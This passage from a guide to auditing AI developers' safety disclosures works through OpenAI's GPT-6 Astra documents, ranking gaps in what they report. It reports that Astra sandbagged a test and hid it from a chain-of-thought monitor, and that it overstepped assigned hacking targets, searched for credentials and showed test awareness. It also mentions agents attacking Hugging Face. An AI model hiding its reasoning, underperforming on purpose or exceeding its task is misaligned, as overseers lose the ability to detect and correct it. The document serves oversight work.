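Outside scrutiny has mostly depended on a developer's permission, but the law is starting to require some of it. The EU's Code of Practice already expects signatories to use outside evaluators or justify having used none, and Illinois's SB 315 goes further. Charnock and colleagues explain that the Illinois law requires large developers to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. From 2028, those developers must also hire a third party every year to audit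 whether they comply with that section of the law.

Such an audit could establish facts that outside readers cannot check. If Corvane promises in its framework to run a hacking test before every major release, the auditor can ask for the records and see whether the company ran one before releasing Tarn 2.

A compliance audit still covers less than an audit of omissions, because the auditor can't fault Corvane for a risk that its framework leaves out or a promise too vague to break. Corvane will also choose and pay the auditor, so readers should ask the same questions about that firm as about Ostrey. And a yearly audit may arrive after Corvane has replaced the model that worried people.

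### What developers have promised on embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the company with access similar to an employee's. METR's three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026 was the first example, and the investigation at OpenAI was the second.

After that investigation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators under an ongoing arrangement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access. According to Charnock and colleagues, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have signalled only general support.

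Neither promise settles how the arrangement will work. Charnock and colleagues list seven questions that developers and evaluators have to answer, including which systems the evaluators can examine, how long they stay, what they can publish and whom they can alert if the company ignores a serious problem. They recommend continuously assessing how the company monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. They also want a detailed public report at least every three months, in which the evaluator would state whether any redaction affects the conclusions. The company would publish a response to the recommendations.

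Developers have reasonable concerns about having evaluators on site. Evaluators may see trade secrets unrelated to their task, their findings could lead to lawsuits or bad publicity, and supporting them takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, limiting what they can take away, and making them wait before they work for a competitor. Banks and nuclear plants already accept outside inspectors on site, so the problems are probably manageable.

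Embedded evaluators could also become too close to the people they work with, especially if they depend on the company for future access. An auditor should record Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitments and their dates, then look for the evaluators' names, their terms of access and their first published report. A promise to admit evaluators provides no information about models the company has already released.

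## Ranking the gaps, worked through on GPT-6 Astra

A careful audit can find dozens of gaps, most of them minor. A company deciding whether to buy Tarn 2, or a regulator deciding what to ask Corvane, needs to know which gaps matter most.

### Scoring a gap

One simple way to rank gaps is to score each from 0 to 3 on four questions and add up the scores:

- *Severity.* How bad is the harm? A 1 means limited or mostly recoverable losses, a 2 means serious harm to many people or to a public institution, and a 3 means mass deaths or a model escaping human control.
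- *Ability.* Do the company's own documents show that the model can do the thing in question? A 3 means they clearly do, a 1 means they contain little evidence either way, and a 0 means they show it can't.
- *Outside access.* Could anyone else supply the missing information? A 0 means outsiders can easily find it or already have, and a 3 means only the developer knows.
- *Reason.* Does the developer have a good reason for its silence? A 3 means no good reason is apparent. A 0 means there is one, and takes the gap off the list whatever its other scores.

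Corvane's silence on political persuasion might score 2, 1, 1 and 3, for a total of 7 out of 12. Its refusal to publish the prompts that got past Tarn 2's filters would score 0 for reason, so it would come off the list.

If Corvane never measures how persuasive Tarn 2 is, its documents will contain no evidence that the model is persuasive, so the gap will score too low on the ability question and rank lower than it should. An auditor who has good outside evidence about similar models can calculate a second total that includes it, and show both.

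The totals are rough because nobody can prove that a point of severity matters exactly as much as a point of outside access. The auditor should therefore change the weights one at a time and report which gaps keep their rank.

### The documents for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published its main documents on GPT-6 Astra over less than eight weeks in 2026:

- **August 7:** In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", its highest level of hacking ability. It promised to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test the model's capabilities.
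- **September 1:** In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and described its new safeguards.
- **September 3:** The company released the model with a launch post, a seven-point safety overview and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).
- **September 9, 22 and 29:** It revised the card and added appendices.

The audit below also draws on OpenAI's two safety frameworks. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for cybersecurity work, got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow within days.

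OpenAI's revisions to the card show why saved copies matter. On September 9, OpenAI expanded its account of what the alignment tests can't establish and removed a chart. On September 22, it corrected Astra's health scores because it had run those tests with the wrong setting. The card's opening summary now also warns that the model's awareness of being tested limits the alignment results. The launch-day overview makes the same seven points but lacks that warning, so someone who read only the overview would have missed it. In a copy of the card from October 20, the last entry in the change log was dated September 29.

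The record of products needs several rows because a result from one set-up reveals little about another. Without special access, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that required a working demonstration of a software flaw. With Daybreak Blue, which relaxes the safeguards for approved defensive work, it completed 92%.

The safeguards also differ between products. In the overview, OpenAI says it monitors for signs of misalignment in all external use of Astra with tools. In the card, it adds that this monitoring doesn't cover one developer interface, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. For some requests through another interface, the monitor can send an alert but can't automatically pause the conversation.

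On September 29, OpenAI launched "dots", Astra-powered agents that work continuously and can send email and messages. It added tests of the dots themselves to the card the same day. In one, a dot had to work out which permissions still applied as it moved from task to task. When OpenAI raised the number of tasks in between from five to ten, the share of runs with a moderate violation rose from 8.6% to 19.7%. Testing the model on single tasks would not have shown this.

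### The coverage matrix

The matrix uses the earlier scale, from 0 (absent, meaning that a search found nothing) to 4 (tested, with a threshold and reasoning). The risks come from the EU's list, OpenAI's past frameworks, the MIT categories and the launch claims. The card is a web page without page numbers, so the references are to its sections, the overview's numbered points and headings in *Path to Astra*.

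| Risk | System card | Safety overview | *Path to Astra* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 4 (10.1.1) | 0 | 0 |
| Chemical weapons | 2 (10.1.1) | 0 | 0 |
| Hacking by users | 4 (10.1.2, 10.2) | 2 (points 1, 2) | 4 ("Assessing", "Robustness") |
| Unauthorised actions by the model | 3 (3, 8.2–8.8) | 3 (point 3) | 3 ("Alignment & monitoring") |
| Evading monitors | 3 (9) | 3 (point 5) | 0 |
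| AI that speeds up AI research | 3 (10.1.3) | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden instructions in email or web pages | 3 (5.2, 12.2) | 2 (point 6) | 0 |
| Emotional dependence | 3 (4.1.2, 6.2) | 0 | 0 |
| Political persuasion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bias against groups of people | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Effects on jobs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Energy and water use | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The biology section is much better than the one in OpenAI's 2025 report on o3, which didn't explain what scores would have changed the company's mind. For Astra, OpenAI gives a threshold, based on human experts' scores, for each of four tests of practical laboratory knowledge. Astra passed three of them, so OpenAI applies the safeguards for its "High" level.

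For the Critical level, OpenAI used four tests of biological design and set the thresholds partly by surveying 14 outside experts. Astra passed none of the tests. For example, it scored 0.528 on predicting which variants of a harmless virus shell would assemble properly, below the threshold of 0.600. OpenAI doesn't say whether it set the newer thresholds before seeing Astra's results, so a strict coder might give this row a 3.

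OpenAI also deals well with refusals. On a test of tacit laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.3% when refusals counted as failures and 90% when they counted as successes. Whether Astra exceeded the 80% threshold therefore depended on the counting method, and OpenAI used the more cautious one.

Chemical weapons get only a 2 because OpenAI says it uses the biological tests as a guide to both, on the grounds that biological threats are potentially more severe. Unauthorised actions get a 3 despite pages of results, because OpenAI says that alignment tests can now block internal use of a model but doesn't say what result would block it.

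### Bad news that OpenAI disclosed

Alarming results that a developer has published aren't gaps, so the auditor should put them in a separate list, which is long for Astra.

OpenAI gave Astra its highest hacking rating and explained why. Its experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and supervised the work without offering ideas. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some security protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. In another test, it took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security firm, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

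OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertises a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. In the card, OpenAI says the score may be inflated because Astra might have seen some of the flaws in training. On a new version of the test with flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended, Astra succeeded 31.5% of the time.

The other major disclosure is that OpenAI has become less able to monitor Astra by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. When OpenAI gave models a rule for writing this reasoning, Astra followed it in 60.9% of medium-length cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%. A model with that much control over its reasoning might be able to hide its intentions.

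OpenAI then told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it. A monitor given only the chain of thought caught Sol nearly every time and Astra less than 11% of the time. If Astra tried this without being told to, OpenAI concludes, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Monitors were far better at catching sabotage when they also had access to the model's actions.

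*Path to Astra* contains none of this, although OpenAI wrote there that it wanted to be transparent about the remaining risks. The overview and the card came out two days later. The delay did little harm, because OpenAI had disclosed the problem by the day the first customers got the model.

The card also gives the figures missing from the overview's claim about flags for serious misbehaviour. Out of 54,218 simulated coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags and Sol 73. If the flags were independent, a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags when OpenAI excluded every task where either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test. Without that exclusion, test awareness might have explained the improvement, since it appeared in 9.6% of Astra's tasks and 2.8% of Sol's. However, Astra was flagged more often than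 Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

Outside evaluators were more cautious about the alignment results. Apollo Research had three days with the model and found signs of test awareness in about half of its samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo believes the low rates of misbehaviour it saw are not substantial evidence about whether Astra is aligned, and OpenAI published that opinion. The UK AI Security Institute's September 2026 tests added evidence that in simulated hacking exercises Astra sometimes attacks targets beyond its assigned task, and that it has abilities that could help it evade monitoring.

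The Michael Dukakis Institute, a policy think tank, writes that OpenAI "disclosed unusually well, including facts against its own interest". It objects that OpenAI also invented the Critical threshold and judged its own model against it. OpenAI's framework supports this objection, because under it an internal group makes recommendations and the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, with oversight from a board committee. Outsiders supplied some of the evidence on Astra, but none had a vote.

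### A gap that closes

OpenAI says in the card that it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new safeguards. It doesn't say how long any pause lasted or whether all the work has resumed. An auditor with only the card would record this as a gap, since the length of a pause helps show how seriously a company took a problem.

The answer is in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI paused certain training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It kept larger training runs for future versions of Astra on hold longer, restarted the biggest on August 28, and was still holding back some smaller experiments on September 1. OpenAI says in another post that it also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. The auditor can cross this gap off and note where the answer was.

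### The five largest gaps

Two of the weak rows in the matrix can be removed from the list because OpenAI has a good reason for each gap. The first is chemical weapons, where OpenAI explains why it relied on biological tests and already applies its High safeguards to both biological and chemical weapons. The second is which jobs customers use Astra for, which OpenAI couldn't have known on launch day. That reason will stop applying as customers use the model, and OpenAI advertises it for "the most demanding professional work", so an auditor should look for usage figures after about six months.

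Bias scores 5 and falls just short of the top five, mainly because outsiders can test for it cheaply and often do.

| Gap | Severity | Ability | Outside access | Reason | Total | Total without outside access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much more monitoring ability OpenAI would accept losing | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 9 |
| When staff began using Astra, and what it could reach | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 11 | 8 |
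| How OpenAI chose its threshold for AI research ability | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Energy and water use | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Political persuasion | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 5 |

The largest gap is a missing number. After reporting that Astra is harder to monitor, OpenAI promises that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It doesn't say what the limit is or how OpenAI would measure it, so under the rewriting method, this is a promise with no quantity. If the next model is even harder to monitor, OpenAI could say that it is still within the limit, and nobody outside the company could show otherwise. OpenAI plans to share more about its approach in the coming months. If it hasn't settled on a number yet, it should say so.

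The gap on internal use is similar to the one in OpenAI's July post about its long-running model. In the card, OpenAI describes "an initial period of restricted deployment" before more of its staff could use Astra as a coding agent. It doesn't give the dates of this period, the number of staff or the systems that Astra could reach. Security is a fair reason to be vague about the systems, but it doesn't justify withholding the dates, which would show whether anyone used the model before the stricter controls of August.

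OpenAI's reasoning about AI research ability is also incomplete. OpenAI gave Astra 41 real bugs from its own experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41. OpenAI says this is below its indicative threshold for High, but doesn't explain in the text how it chose the threshold. An appendix added on September 22 says only that Astra remains below the Critical threshold. Readers would want to know how close Astra came to High. The tests are fairly new, which partly excuses OpenAI for not committing to a firm cut-off.

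The card contains one figure useful for estimating energy use. Part of the automated search for jailbreaks took the equivalent of an estimated 200,000 hours on an older Nvidia chip. If each hour used 0.4 kilowatt-hours, that would be 80 megawatt-hours. The card gives no equivalent figure for training the model or answering users, which almost certainly take far more energy. OpenAI may not want competitors to work out the size of its training runs, but that is a weaker reason for withholding the energy used per answer.

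OpenAI's best defence on persuasion is its governance framework's argument that monitoring suits manipulation better than testing does. But the misuse monitors described in the card cover biological, chemical and hacking risks, and OpenAI reports no monitoring for influence campaigns. Persuasion ranks last partly because of the ability question's side effect. If an auditor uses the persuasion experiments described earlier to raise the ability score from 1 to 3, persuasion's total becomes 8 and it moves ahead of energy.

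The last column shows what happens when one weight changes. A regulator might give outside access no weight, because it can demand any figure and has little reason to care whether outsiders could find it. Persuasion then moves ahead of energy, 5 to 4. If the weight on severity is doubled instead, the two tie at 8. The other three gaps remain the top three when any one weight is doubled or dropped, so an auditor can be fairly confident about them, but the order of the last two is a matter of judgement.

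### Putting the findings to the developer

The auditor should send the findings to the developer before publishing them. Developers often know of a document the auditor missed, and they may have a reason that no outsider would guess. Each finding should name the document, its date and the section, and end with a question that the company can answer briefly. For Astra, the questions might be:

1. What limit have you set on further loss of monitoring ability, and how do you measure it? If you haven't set one, when will you?
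2. On what date did staff first use Astra, and when did the period of restricted use begin and end?
3. How did you choose the High threshold for the research debugging test, and what score would reach it?
4. How much energy did training Astra take, and how much does a typical answer take?
5. Did you test Astra for persuasion or monitor its use for influence campaigns, and have you published anything about either?
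6. Which government agencies tested Astra's hacking ability, as you promised on August 7?

The last question is about a promise that OpenAI may well have kept. The card includes outside capability tests by Irregular and the non-profit SecureBio, but no government measurement of Astra's hacking ability.

Two to four weeks is a reasonable deadline. The auditor should save fresh copies of every document before writing, since the company may respond by quietly editing one. A finding that might help an attacker should go to the company's security team first, without a publication date.

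Different answers call for different changes to the record:

| The developer's answer | What the auditor does |
|---|---|
| It points to a public document | Saves the document, rescores the risk and credits the company |
| It says that it ran the test but won't share the result | Keeps the coverage score and quotes the statement with its date |
| It gives a reason for its silence | Rescores the reason only |
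| It promises to publish later | Records the promise and checks on the date given |
| It disputes the auditor's judgement | Corrects any factual error and prints the objection beside the finding |
| It doesn't reply | Writes "no reply by" and the deadline |

A private assurance shouldn't raise a coverage score, because other readers can't check it. The auditor also shouldn't treat a missing reply as an admission. Most developers in the AI Agent Index never replied, and a small company may have nobody whose job is to answer such letters.

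This ranking of Astra's gaps is provisional because OpenAI has not had the chance to respond, and a reply could change the order a good deal. If OpenAI published its limit on how much monitoring ability can be lost, the largest gap would close, and the dates of internal use would become the most important thing to ask about. If it replied that it had not yet chosen a limit, the gap would stay open, but readers would know that the promise in the card doesn't yet constrain the company.
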